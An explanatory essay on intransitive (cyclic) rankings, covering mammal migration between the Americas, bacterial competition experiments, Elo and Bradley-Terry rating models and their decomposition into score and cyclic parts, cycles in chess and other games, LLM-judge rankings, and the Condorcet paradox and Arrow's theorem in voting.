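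The success of armadillos and sloths was in line with that of other southern mammals. Carrillo and colleagues picked southern emigrants at random thousands of times and compared the results with the real ones. The order that includes armadillos had 17 genera in South America and 5 immigrant genera in North America, while the order of sloths and anteaters had 16 and 9. Neither number of immigrants differed significantly from what would be expected by chance. According to *In the Wake of Invasion*, ground sloths reached North America about 9 million years ago, long before the land bridge was complete.

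### What a cycle would require

Suppose every species has an absolute score. Two northern species score 5 and 6, two southern species score 2 and 3, and a southern sloth scores 7. The northern average is 5.5 and the southern average is 4. When each northern species meets each southern one, the north wins four of the six contests and the sloth wins the other two. The north is stronger in general even though it loses to the sloth, but there is no cycle, because the sloth is the strongest species.

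If those six results stay the same but the sloth now loses to both of its southern neighbours, the results form a cycle. The sloth beats the northern species, the northern species beat the sloth's neighbours, and the neighbours beat the sloth. An observer who sees only contests between the continents cannot tell the two cases apart, because they differ only in the sloth's results within South America.

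Klimenko fills this gap with the remark that armadillos and sloths do not seem particularly competitive, but the fossil counts give this impression little support. Their orders, with 17 and 16 genera, were among the most varied native groups in Pleistocene South America, while two native orders of hoofed mammals had 8 and 5. Genus counts do not show which animals would win a contest, but they make it hard to call armadillos and sloths weak.

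The North and South American mammals may not have competed. Klimenko lists the occupation of niches among the signs of intransitivity, since an established fauna may be strong against familiar competitors and vulnerable to a new one. But an immigrant species that lives on food no other species was eating has not beaten a competitor, so its arrival doesn't count as one of the three wins a cycle needs.

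A cycle needs at least three members, so the two faunas taken as wholes cannot form one. Three faunas could, even if every species had an absolute rank, just as the three teams of pencils can.

### Scores against different reference groups

Behind the example is a general claim. If an animal ranks low among its neighbours and high among strangers, its strength is relative, and Klimenko holds that relative strength goes with intransitivity. The group score makes this precise. Let the reference group contain rivals C₁, C₂ and so on, with weights g₁, g₂ and so on, which might be how common each rival is. The score of A against this group G is its weighted average margin:

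r_G(A) = [g₁·m(A,C₁) + g₂·m(A,C₂) + …] / (g₁ + g₂ + …)

A sloth has one score against the species of South America and another against those of North America. Klimenko proves two propositions about what happens to such scores when the comparison group changes.

By Proposition 1, the size of the gap between two options' scores is the same for every reference group exactly when the margins are additive. To see that additive margins are sufficient, suppose m(A,C) = r(A) − r(C). Then A's score against a group is r(A) minus the group's average r, and B's score is r(B) minus the same average. The difference between their scores is therefore r(A) − r(B) for every group.

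For the other direction, assume that the gap never changes and compare two groups with one member each. Against C alone, the gap between A and B is m(A,C) − m(B,C). Against B alone, it is m(A,B), because B's margin against itself is zero. The two gaps must be equal, so m(A,B) = m(A,C) − m(B,C). This makes the cycle sum of A, B and C zero. The same holds for every triple, so the margins are additive.

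Proposition 2, which concerns only the order, is that there is no cycle if every reference group puts the options in the same order. Suppose there were a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Against B alone, A has a positive score and C a negative one, so A ranks above C. Against C alone, A has a negative score and C has zero, so C ranks above A. The two groups give different orders, which contradicts the assumption. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock outranks paper when the reference group is scissors, but paper outranks rock when it is paper. The proof also works if A ties with B, or B with C, so it covers triples with ties, like the employee's options in the fire. Any longer cycle contains a triple of one of these kinds.

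Klimenko adds that, conversely, a transitive preference "uniquely determines the ordering irrespective of the reference group". This is nearly right if a margin records only who won, with +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If the preference is transitive and A beats B, then A also beats everything that B beats, and at least ties with everything that B ties with. A therefore does at least as well as B against every rival, so no choice of group can put B ahead, which is Klimenko's Proposition B1. The two species can still tie if the group contains only one rival and both beat it, since both then score +1. They cannot tie if the group contains all the options, because the contest between A and B then counts too.

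The remark is false for graded margins. In the first section's example, A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2 and A beats C by 1, which gives the order A, B, C without a cycle. But if C is the reference group, A scores 1 and B scores 2, so B comes first even though A beats B directly.

A fixed order requires that whenever A beats B, A also does at least as well as B against every other option. This condition is stronger than having no cycles but weaker than having additive margins. For probabilities, it corresponds to strong stochastic transitivity. The table gives an example of each case.

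| A over B | B over C | A over C | Cycle? | Same order for every group? | Same gaps for every group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | no | yes | no |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | no | no | no |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | yes | no | no |

In the second row, A always leads B, by 2 when B is the group and by 1 when C is the group.

A change in the mammals' order proves a cycle only if the scores count wins and losses. In the invented case where the sloth loses at home, it scores −1 against its two southern neighbours and +1 against the two northern species, while each neighbour scores −1 against the northern species. The sloth therefore ranks below its neighbours in the south and above them in the north, which cannot happen without a cycle. But palaeontologists don't have records of wins and losses, only numbers of genera and rates of spread, which are matters of degree. If sloths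 ranked low in the south and high in the north by such a measure, that would prove only that the margins are not additive.

### Tiers, and cycles at different scales

The transitive closure, which treats options in a cycle as equal, sorts species into strictly ordered tiers. If species A beats species B, the two share a tier when a chain of wins or ties leads from B back to A. Otherwise, A is in a higher tier. Species that tie always share a tier.

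Suppose three large predators beat one another in a cycle, three small predators do the same, and every large predator beats every small one. If each species' score is its average result against all six, counting a win as +1, a loss as −1 and itself as 0, then every large predator scores (1 − 1 + 3)/6 = +0.5 and every small one scores −0.5.

Klimenko proves that such scores always respect the tiers, as long as the reference group includes every species. If A is in a higher tier than B, no chain leads back from B to A. If B did better than A against some third species C, then B would at least tie with C, and C would at least tie with A, which would form such a chain. So A does at least as well as B against every third species, and it also beats B. Scores based on graded margins may not respect the tiers. If A beats B by 1 and C by 1, and B beats C by 10, each species has its own tier, with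 A at the top, but the average margins are 0.67 for A and 3 for B.

Tiers have a practical weakness, which is that one odd result can merge them all. Take ten species in a perfect order, so that there are ten tiers, and let the last species beat the first. There is now a chain from every species to every other, and only one tier is left, although 44 of the 45 results fit the old order and only 8 of the 120 triples are cyclic. For this reason ecologists often measure how cyclic a community is by degree. One index, which *A Mechanism of Food‐Web Complexity Emergence Under Multiple Environmental Drivers* applies to food webs, looks at how much the species differ in their number of wins:

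RI = 1 − (V − V_min) / (V_max − V_min)

V is the variance of the win totals, V_max is its value for a perfect order, and V_min is the smallest value possible with that many species. RI is 0 for a perfect order and 1 when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. For the ten species, V is 6.65, V_max is 8.25 and V_min is 0.25, so RI is 0.2.

The predators form cycles among close rivals but are ordered on a large scale. Klimenko calls this local intransitivity with global transitivity. Anyone who doesn't care about differences within a tier can treat such a system as ordered.

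Conversely, close rivals can be in order while the larger group contains a cycle. Imagine twelve species placed like the hours on a clock, where each beats the five that follow it clockwise, loses to the five before it and ties with the one opposite. Any six neighbours form a consistent order. From 12 to 5, for instance, 12 beats all the others, 1 beats all but 12, and so on. But 12 beats 4, 4 beats 8, and 8 beats 12. All twelve species share one tier, so the tiers don't help, and someone who studied only one side of the clock would see no cycle. If sloths really were part of a cycle across the two continents, it would be of this kind, and each continent could have had a consistent order of its own before they met.

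Klimenko ran a simulation in which a large-scale cycle of this sort appears over time. Each competitor has a benefit, which counts in its favour, and a risk, which counts against it. Competitors meet in pairs, and the loser copies the winner with small random changes. If the comparison takes full account of risk, the population settles into a steady state. If it largely ignores small differences in risk, benefit and risk climb together until the population collapses to low benefit and low risk, and the cycle repeats, usually about every 100 steps. For most of each cycle, the results look almost the same as those of a system with an absolute ranking. Klimenko compares this to turbine makers who trim their safety margins a little with each new model. Each model is more efficient than the last, until a small change in the fuel makes the newest one fail.

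### Experiments on living competitors

Researchers can stage a contest between every pair of bacterial strains and then put all the strains together, which nobody can do with fossils. Much of the interest in cycles comes from asking why one strong species doesn't drive out the rest. If every species loses to some other, there is no overall winner, and a cycle might keep them all alive.

The best-known test, in *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock-paper-scissors* (Kerr, Riley, Feldman and Bohannan, 2002), used three strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*: one that makes a toxin, one that is sensitive to it and one that is resistant. The toxin maker kills the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because resistance slows growth. The resistant strain outgrows the toxin maker, because making the toxin slows growth further.

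All three strains survived on plates, where bacteria compete only with their neighbours, but only the resistant strain survived in shaken flasks, where every strain met every other. In the flasks, the toxin maker wiped out the sensitive strain, which was the only one that could outcompete the resistant strain. The cycle was the same in both settings, so a cycle alone is not enough to preserve diversity. *Landscapes of Biochemical Warfare* describes the same contrast in computer models, where three cyclic competitors last for a long time if individuals move little, but not if they move a lot.

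Cycles are not necessary for diversity either. In *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities* (2023), Chang, Bajić and colleagues isolated bacteria from 12 stable laboratory communities and ran hundreds of contests between pairs. In many pairs, one species drove out the other, even though both had survived in the full community. The contests were strongly ordered, which is not what one would expect if cycles kept the species together. In a statement from CNB-CSIC, a Spanish research centre, co-author Alvaro Sanchez said that the experiments ruled out rock-paper-scissors and that the most abundant species also tended to be the strongest in pairs.

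The pairs had an order, but the species at the bottom did not disappear. *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* (Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi, 2026) offers an explanation that needs no cycles. It uses a standard model in which each species grows up to a limit, set at 1, and each competitor lowers that limit in proportion to the competitor's numbers. One species drives out another if its effect on the other is greater than 1 and the other's effect on it is less than 1.

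A small case of this model shows how a competitor that loses to another can survive when a third is present. Each unit of A lowers B's limit by 1.2, each unit of C lowers A's limit by 0.5, and there are no other effects. If A and B are alone, A grows to 1, B's limit falls to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and B dies out. If C is present, it grows to 1 and holds A down to 0.5. B's limit is then 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, and all three coexist. A's exclusion of B is the only exclusion among the three pairs, so the exclusions cannot form a cycle.

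Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi ran the model many times with pools of 80 species whose effects on one another were random. Where competition was strong and varied enough, most of the stable communities included at least one pair that could not have lived together without the other species. In a community of ten species, up to about 60 per cent of pairs could be like this, close to the 60 to 70 per cent found in some laboratory experiments. This removes the main reason for assuming hidden cycles, though it does not prove that such indirect help kept the communities of Chang and colleagues together.

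Pairwise results can also predict the larger community well. Granada Agudelo, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive interactions among rhizobia determine their symbiotic fitness*, studied nine strains of bacteria that live in the roots of *Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant. They gave seedlings each of the 36 possible pairs and measured how much of each strain was in the roots after 28 days. They found no cycles among the 84 triples, whereas about 21 would have been cyclic if a coin toss had decided every pair. A strain's average dominance over its rivals, a group score, then predicted the ranking in mixtures of six and eight strains. The researchers left the weakest strain out of the mixtures because it had almost vanished in the paired tests.

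Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi acknowledge that it is still unclear how common cycles are outside the laboratory. The review *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* lists reports of them in coral reefs, lizards and bacteria, but notes that environmental changes may affect which species is stronger. If A beats B in a wet year and B beats C in a dry one, the combined results may form a cycle that doesn't exist in any single year.

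*Mechanisms of biodiversity between Campylobacter sequence types in a flock of broiler–breeder chickens* estimates the probability that each type of the gut bacterium *Campylobacter* outcompetes each other type in a flock of breeding chickens. The types form a strong hierarchy, with most of those near the top beating nearly all those below, but a few lower types beat some of the higher ones. Some types never occurred together, so the analysis fills in their missing results at random, and it counts an average of 125 cyclic triples. Random results make about one triple in four cyclic, so some of the 125 probably come from the gaps in the data.

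## Chess and other games: separating a player's rating from cyclic match-ups

Chess sites and football leagues record who beat whom, and rating systems condense these records into one number per player or team. These ratings form an absolute ranking with additive margins, so they leave out anything specific to a pairing, such as a playing style that troubles one opponent and suits another. With enough results, statisticians can measure how much the ratings leave out.

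### One number per player

Arpad Elo designed the best-known rating system for chess, and football and basketball have since adopted versions of it. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A,B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r(A) − r(B))/400))

Players with equal ratings have an even chance. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger player a 64 per cent chance, 200 points gives 76 per cent and 400 points gives 91 per cent. After each game, the ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected result. A player with a 76 per cent chance gains 0.24 of a fixed step after a win and drops 0.76 of it after a loss.

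Elo's formula is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each player has a positive strength g, and A beats B with probability g(A)/(g(A) + g(B)), so a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. A player's Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of this strength, plus a constant.

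In this model, odds multiply. If A is a 3 to 1 favourite against B, and B is a 2 to 1 favourite against C, then A must be a 6 to 1 favourite against C. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so if we define the margin between two players as the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds), margins add.

Ratings cannot represent most tables of results. A table for n players has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair could have its own probability. The ratings provide only n − 1 free numbers, because adding the same amount to every rating changes nothing. For 20 players, that is 19 numbers for 190 pairs. The model cannot represent a cycle, and it can only give rock, paper and scissors the same rating. It also rules out many tables without cycles. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.6 each, the model requires A to beat C with probability 0.69. It cannot fit a table where A beats C with probability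 0.8 instead, even though that table would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

### Splitting a table of margins

Any complete table of margins is the sum of a part that scores can express and a part they cannot. Singh and Davidov credit this result to Jiang and colleagues (2011), who used combinatorial Hodge theory, and to Saari, who used linear algebra. It can also be derived using only averages.

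Let s(A) be A's group score against all n players, counting A as 0 against itself. The score part of the margin between A and B is s(A) − s(B), and the cyclic part is whatever remains:

c(A,B) = m(A,B) − [s(A) − s(B)]

Each player's cyclic margins add up to zero. Player A's direct margins against all opponents add up to n·s(A), because s(A) is their average. The score differences also add up to n·s(A), because every win for one player is an equal loss for another, so all the players' scores add up to zero. A's cyclic margins are the direct margins minus the score differences, so the two totals cancel. A player whose direct margins are above the score differences against some opponents must therefore be below them by the same total against others.

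The two parts are therefore orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them pair by pair and adding the products gives zero. For any scores t, we can group the sum of [t(A) − t(B)]·c(A,B) over all pairs by player. Each player A then contributes t(A) times the total of A's cyclic margins, which is zero.

The score part and the cyclic part are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of squared margins in the table, which gives each part's share of the total. The average margins are also the best-fitting scores by squared error, since any other scores would add to the error without removing any of the cyclic part.

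The average margins recover the score part exactly, however large the cyclic part is. Suppose we build a table from ratings r and then add cyclic margins that total zero for every player. A's average margin over the whole group is then r(A) minus the mean rating, because the cyclic margins cancel.

The table below splits the first section's example with margins of 4, 4 and 1, whose group scores were +1, 0 and −1.

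| | Margin | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B over C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| A over C | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Sum of squares | 33 | 6 | 27 |

The products of the two parts are 3, 3 and −6, which sum to zero. The cyclic part accounts for 27/33, or 82 per cent, of the sum of the squared margins. With three players, each cyclic margin is a third of the cycle sum, as in the first section. With n players, the cyclic margin of a pair is the total of the cycle sums of all triples containing that pair, divided by n.

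Singh and Davidov mix the two patterns in different amounts. Listing the margins in the order A over B, A over C, B over C, they take a·(1, 2, 1) + b·(1, −1, 1), where a and b are not negative. A then leads B by a + b, B leads C by a + b, and A leads C by 2a − b. This gives three thresholds:

- The margins are additive only if b = 0.
- They are strongly transitive if a exceeds 2b, because A's lead over C is then larger than the other two leads.
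- They are free of cycles if a exceeds b/2, because A then still beats C.

The first section's table keeps a at 1 and raises b from 0 to 3, passing all three thresholds. In this mixture, strong transitivity fails once the cyclic part accounts for more than one ninth of the squared margins, and a cycle appears once it accounts for more than two thirds.

### When some pairs never meet

Plain averages recover the score part only if every pair has met. Suppose A, B and C have true ratings of 10, 9 and 0 with no cyclic part, and that A plays only B, while B also plays C. A's average margin is +1, and B's is (−1 + 9)/2 = +4. B looks better than A only because B had an easier opponent. Statisticians instead choose the scores that best fit the matches played, which here recovers the gaps of 1 and 9 exactly. Fang and colleagues point out that a global ranking also needs a chain of comparisons connecting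 all the players. If two leagues never play each other, their results can't determine the difference between their levels.

Missing matches can also hide cycles. If A and C never meet in the 4, 4, 1 example, scores of 4, 0 and −4 fit the remaining margins perfectly, and nothing in the data suggests a cycle. Suppose instead that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 1, while A never meets C and B never meets D. No scores fit these margins, but there is no triple to test because no three players have all met one another. Mathematicians call such a remainder the harmonic part of the table, and it vanishes once every pair has met.

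If the data are wins and losses, even a full schedule doesn't guarantee that a Bradley–Terry fit recovers the score part. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, explain that the fit matches probabilities, whereas the split applies to the log-odds. In the three-player game from the first section, player 1 wins 55 per cent of games against each of the others, and player 2 beats player 3 in 95 per cent. Averaging the log-odds puts player 2 about 136 Elo points ahead of player 1, while the Bradley–Terry fit puts player 2 about 77 points ahead. Both sets of scores wrongly make player 2 the favourite against player 1. We have to add the cyclic part to recover player 1's 55 per cent.

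### Where cycles occur in games

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind studied whether cycles are more common among weak, middling or strong players. They looked at nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and the computer game StarCraft II. They generated about 1,000 artificial players per game by running standard search programs with different depths and random seeds, including some programs that tried to lose. The StarCraft II players instead came from the training of an AI system called AlphaStar. The researchers then tabulated how the players in each game did against one another.

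They sorted the players into what they call Nash clusters instead of counting cycles. A Nash equilibrium of the table is a way of picking players at random, with fixed probabilities, so that no single player beats the mixture on average. The players in the mixture form the first cluster. Removing them and finding the equilibrium of the rest gives the second cluster, and so on. In rock-paper-scissors with an open hand that loses to everything, the equilibrium plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, so these three form the first cluster and the open hand forms the second. If the players have a strict order, every cluster has only one player, so a large cluster is a sign of cycles.

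Nash clusters merge less easily than the tiers in the section on mammals. In that section's example, ten species were ranked in order, except that the last beat the first, and this single upset put all ten in one tier. With the same results, the first, second and last species form one Nash cluster, and each of the other seven has its own.

In all the real games, the clusters were small among the weakest players, largest in the middle and small again among the strongest, so a plot of skill against cluster size looks like a spinning top. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that players of medium skill have many styles that counter one another, that style matters less at the top, and that few strategies lose to everyone. In Blotto, which game theorists study but few people play for fun, the clusters instead kept growing as skill increased.

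They also proved that the rules of Go allow a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Each player first uses one half of the board to encode an identity number in the order in which they place their stones. Both players then look up the two numbers in a fixed table to find who is supposed to win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of winners, including an enormous cycle. Nobody plays Go this way, so the proof is about potential intransitivity in Klimenko's sense and doesn't show how often real players form cycles.

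In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) studied human players. They collected over a billion games from two online chess sites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server, and sampled 120,000 games a month from Lichess. Most pairs of players never meet, so they grouped players into bands by rating and treated each band as a single player. One band counted as beating another if it had the better average result with white and black combined.

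To count cycles, Sanjaya and colleagues made a matrix with a 1 wherever the rating band in the row beat the band in the column, and a 0 elsewhere. The diagonal of this matrix's cube gives the number of three-band cycles that pass through each band. These counts were highest for ratings between about 1300 and 1700. The same range had the largest Nash clusters and contained most of the players. The researchers suggest that players get stuck there because they have to learn to beat so many different styles.

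The evidence for this explanation is weak. Each band averages over many players, so a cycle among bands doesn't imply a cycle among players, and differences in style can cancel out within a band. Neighbouring bands are almost evenly matched, so chance can decide which comes out ahead. If two bands had no games against each other, the researchers filled in the result that Elo's formula predicts, and these predictions alone never form a cycle. Gaps are most likely at very low and very high ratings, where there are few players, so filling them may account for some of the narrowing at both ends. Most players would probably have middling ratings even if cycles didn't hold anyone back.

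### Games that are ordered but not additive

Bertrand and colleagues argue that real games are mostly ordered, and that the trouble with Elo lies in its assumption of additivity. They give each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v, and set

log-odds of A beating B = v(A)·v(B)·[u(A) − u(B)]

If every consistency is positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, so there are no cycles. A player with high consistency more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. If every consistency is 1, the formula reduces to Elo's.

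With strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0 and consistencies of about 0.12, 3.43 and 1.72, this model reproduces all three winning chances in the three-player game that Elo gets wrong. Player 1 is the strongest but so inconsistent that their matches are all close to even. Player 2 is weaker but very consistent, and so beats player 3 almost every time.

A more general version of the same formula can also produce cycles. Each player has two numbers, x and y, which define a point in the plane, and the log-odds of A beating B are x(A)·y(B) − y(A)·x(B). Bertrand and colleagues prove that the players have an order if the origin lies outside their points, and that they all belong to one cycle if the points surround the origin. They also prove that any table of log-odds is a sum of tables of this form, at most one of which is ordered.

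To test the model, they hid a fifth of the entries in Czarnecki and colleagues' tables of artificial players and predicted them from the rest. The predictions had smaller squared errors than Elo's in most games, and the improvement was larger in games that researchers consider cyclic, such as Blotto and a simplified form of poker. Part of the improvement comes from using more numbers per player, although in a few games more numbers did not help.

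Bertrand and colleagues also fitted the model to 4.7 million chess games between strong Lichess players and 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games. For chess, the largest pattern was fully ordered once they kept only pairs of players with more than 80 games. StarCraft looked less ordered, even for pairs with more than 200 games. They conclude that both games are transitive, but they call a game transitive if its largest pattern is ordered, even if smaller patterns produce cycles.

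### Models that estimate both parts

Recent statistical models keep the scores and add cyclic margins only where the data support them. Singh and Davidov applied such a model to the 2022–23 season of the English Premier League, in which each of 20 teams played every other team twice. They defined the margin as the difference in expected goals, a measure of the quality of a team's chances. A model with scores alone fitted badly, and a test rejected it (p < 0.001). Their method then selected cyclic margins for three groups of three teams. The table shows what the published estimates imply for these teams.

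| Match | Margin from scores alone | Margin with the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
| Aston Villa over Brighton | −0.64 | +0.54 |
| Brighton over West Ham | +0.68 | +1.86 |
| West Ham over Aston Villa | −0.04 | +1.14 |
| Chelsea over Liverpool | −0.61 | +0.49 |
| Liverpool over Manchester United | +0.11 | +1.21 |
| Manchester United over Chelsea | +0.50 | +1.60 |
| Leeds over Leicester | −0.17 | +0.90 |
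| Leicester over Manchester City | −1.48 | −0.41 |
| Manchester City over Leeds | +1.65 | +2.72 |

The first two groups form cycles. The third does not, because Manchester City's score is high enough that it still beats Leicester after the correction. However, the other two teams switch order, and Leeds now beats Leicester.

Each pair played only two matches, which is very little evidence for choosing three groups out of 1,140 possible ones, and the LASSO, another standard selection method, chose none. Singh and Davidov calculate that someone who knew the cyclic part could expect to win 19.5 units over a full round of matches by betting one unit at a time against a bookmaker who relied on scores alone. This calculation assumes that the fitted model is true and does not test it on new matches.

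The gains are clearer in their simulations, where the true margins are known. With 20 players, 30 comparisons per pair and two cyclic triples, the new method picked the wrong favourite in 0.7 of the 190 pairs on average. A model with scores alone got 3.8 wrong, and estimating every pair separately got 8.1 wrong because each estimate relied on only 30 noisy results.

Okahara and colleagues ask whether known facts about a pair can explain its cyclic margin. A fact about the pair, such as whether two animals are mates, can contribute to a cycle, but facts about individuals can't. For example, adding a fixed amount to every male's score leaves every cycle sum unchanged.

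The main example is a record of 10,693 fights among ten canaries between June 1936 and March 1937. Shoemaker, who published the record in 1939, noticed that males usually dominated females, but that a female tended to dominate her own mate in the breeding season. In the fitted model, being male adds 1.77 to the log-odds of beating an unrelated female, which gives a winning chance of about 85 per cent. Between mates, a correction of −1.94 outweighs this advantage and makes the female a slight favourite. In one of the cycles in the results, a female dominates her mate, her mate dominates another male, and that male dominates her.

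The score part accounts for 57 per cent of the squared log-odds among the canaries, and the cyclic part for 43 per cent. Sex and mating explain 82 per cent of the score part but only 34 per cent of the cyclic part. Pooling the seasons may explain some of the rest, since dominance within a pair can reverse during breeding.

The same method can also show that the data are inconclusive about whether there is an order. From 503 recorded encounters among nine guanacos, relatives of the llama, it gives a 63 per cent probability that the animals have a consistent order. Only the one adult male has a clear rank, which is last.

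Okahara and colleagues also tested each model's error ranges in simulations with ten competitors. The ranges were meant to contain the true log-odds for a pair 95 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model's ranges contained the true value only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the new model's. The test favours the new model because the simulated data came from it, but the result shows how misleading the usual error ranges can be when the cyclic part is large.

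### Getting one list from a cyclic table

A league or a search engine may need a single list even if the results contain cycles. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, give an example with four items and these margins in log-odds:

- A beats B by 15 and D by 8.
- B beats C by 5 and D by 2.
- C beats A by 25.
- D beats C by 6.

Three sensible rules give three different lists. The last column adds up every item's margins over the items below it, counting upsets as negative.

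| Rule | List | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest upsets | A, B, D, C | 11 |
| Highest average margin | C, A, D, B | 35 |
| Largest total | C, A, B, D | 39 |

The first rule produces a ranking with only one upset, but that upset is C's win by 25, the largest margin in the table. Ranking by average margin puts D above B, although B beats D. If the comparisons are independent, the ranking with the largest total has the highest likelihood, which gives statisticians a reason to prefer it.

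Finding the list with the largest total is impractical for many items, because every known method needs a search that grows very quickly with their number. Liu and colleagues prove that it is easy if the log-odds have the form x(A)·y(B) − y(A)·x(B), which covers both Bradley–Terry and some cyclic tables. Each item is drawn as an arrow from the origin to its point (x, y), and one extra arrow is added so that all the arrows sum to zero. The list with the largest total takes the items in anticlockwise order, starting just after the extra arrow.

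They tested this on 3,600 small tables in which language models judged other AI systems' answers. The formula captured 89.2 per cent of the squared log-odds. In tables with a cycle of three, the gap between the new lists and the best possible total was 44 per cent smaller than the gap for lists based on average results.

A language model's rank can also depend heavily on the reference group. A common method, used by the benchmark AlpacaEval, compares every model's answers with those of one baseline model, so the reference group has only one member. Models are ranked by how often a judge, itself a language model, prefers their answers to the baseline's. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used each of 20 models from 2023 and 2024 in turn as the baseline, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20 per cent of the models kept the same rank in all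 20 lists. The judge's preferences sometimes formed cycles on individual questions, but the overall win rates contained none. Ranks can change with the baseline even without a cycle between whole models if strong transitivity fails. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent.

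## Majority votes: usually an order, sometimes a cycle

A vote between two options has a margin, just as a match does. It is the number of voters who prefer one option minus the number who prefer the other. If every voter ranks all the options, the rankings determine the result of every pairwise vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed that the majority's preferences can form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is an order. Political scientists call this the Condorcet paradox.

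The smallest example has three voters and three options:

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever option wins, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to it. Average margins don't identify a winner either, since all three group scores are zero.

Suppose the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it is between C and A, C wins and then loses to B. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

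### Why one electorate has an order and another a cycle

If voter 3 changes their ranking to C, B, A, then B beats both other options and C beats A, so majority rule gives the order B, C, A. In Klimenko's terms, the new electorate has current transitivity, although the rule can still produce cycles for other sets of rankings.

Voter 3's change lowers the cycle sum of Condorcet's voters, m(A,B) + m(B,C) + m(C,A), from 3 to 1. A voter with the ranking A, B, C adds 1 to each of the first two margins and subtracts 1 from the third, which adds 1 to the sum. The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B also add 1 each, while the other three possible rankings subtract 1 each. The cycle sum is therefore the number of voters with one of the first three rankings minus the number with one of the other three. A large cycle sum does not guarantee a cycle. If every voter ranks the options A, B, C, the sum equals the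 number of voters, but the order is unanimous.

In 1953 McGarvey proved that majority rule can produce any pattern of pairwise winners. To make A beat B without affecting any other pair, add two voters. One ranks A first, B second, then the remaining options in some order. The other ranks those remaining options in reverse, followed by A and then B. The two voters agree on A over B and cancel each other out on every other pair. Doing this for A over B, B over C and C over A gives Condorcet's three rankings, twice each. In *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections*, Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) point out that a set of dice is also an election of this kind, with each die as a candidate and each possible throw of all the dice together as a voter.

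### Rankings that fit on one line

Majority cycles cannot occur if the voters' rankings are single-peaked, a condition that the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if one can place the options on a line, for example from left to right, so that every voter has a favourite and, on each side of it, likes options less the farther away they are.

This prevents cycles because, of any three options on the line, no voter ranks the middle one last. If M is the middle option, a voter whose favourite is M or lies to its left prefers M to the option on the right, and a voter whose favourite lies to the right of M prefers M to the option on the left. In a cycle of three, M would lose to one of the others, X, and X would lose to the remaining option, Y. Any two majorities share at least one voter, and that voter would prefer Y to X and X to M. Since no voter ranks M last,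 there can be no cycle of three. With an odd number of voters there are no ties, so any longer cycle would contain a cycle of three and is also impossible.

Condorcet's voters fail the condition because each option is some voter's last choice, including whichever option is placed in the middle of the line. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, recommends checking this as an exercise.

Under this condition, the winner is the favourite of the middle voter when voters are lined up by their favourites. That voter and everyone to their left prefer it to any option further right, and together they are a majority. By the same reasoning, it also beats any option further left. An option that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner.

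Placing voters on a single line is a strong assumption if they care about several issues at once. Barbaro and Kurella (2025) explain in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* that with more than one dimension, a Condorcet winner is guaranteed only if voters' positions are symmetric in a way that is very unlikely in a large election. Without that symmetry, a cycle among three options can extend to all the options.

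### Arrow's theorem

One might hope that some rule other than majority voting would turn any set of rankings into an order. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no rule can do so while meeting a few modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in roughly this form:

- Any rankings: the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
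- Order: the result is always an order, perhaps with ties.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
- No dictator: there is no single voter whose preferences always prevail.
- Independence: the result for A and B depends only on how voters rank those two.

With three or more options and at least two voters, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority rule fails only the order condition.

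If we drop that condition, the theorem implies that certain rules must sometimes produce cycles. Suppose a rule decides each pair using only the voters' rankings of that pair, and never declares a tie. Unless it has a dictator or sometimes overrides a unanimous preference, it produces a cycle for some set of rankings. For example, a rule that always lists the options alphabetically never cycles, but it puts A above B even if everyone prefers B.

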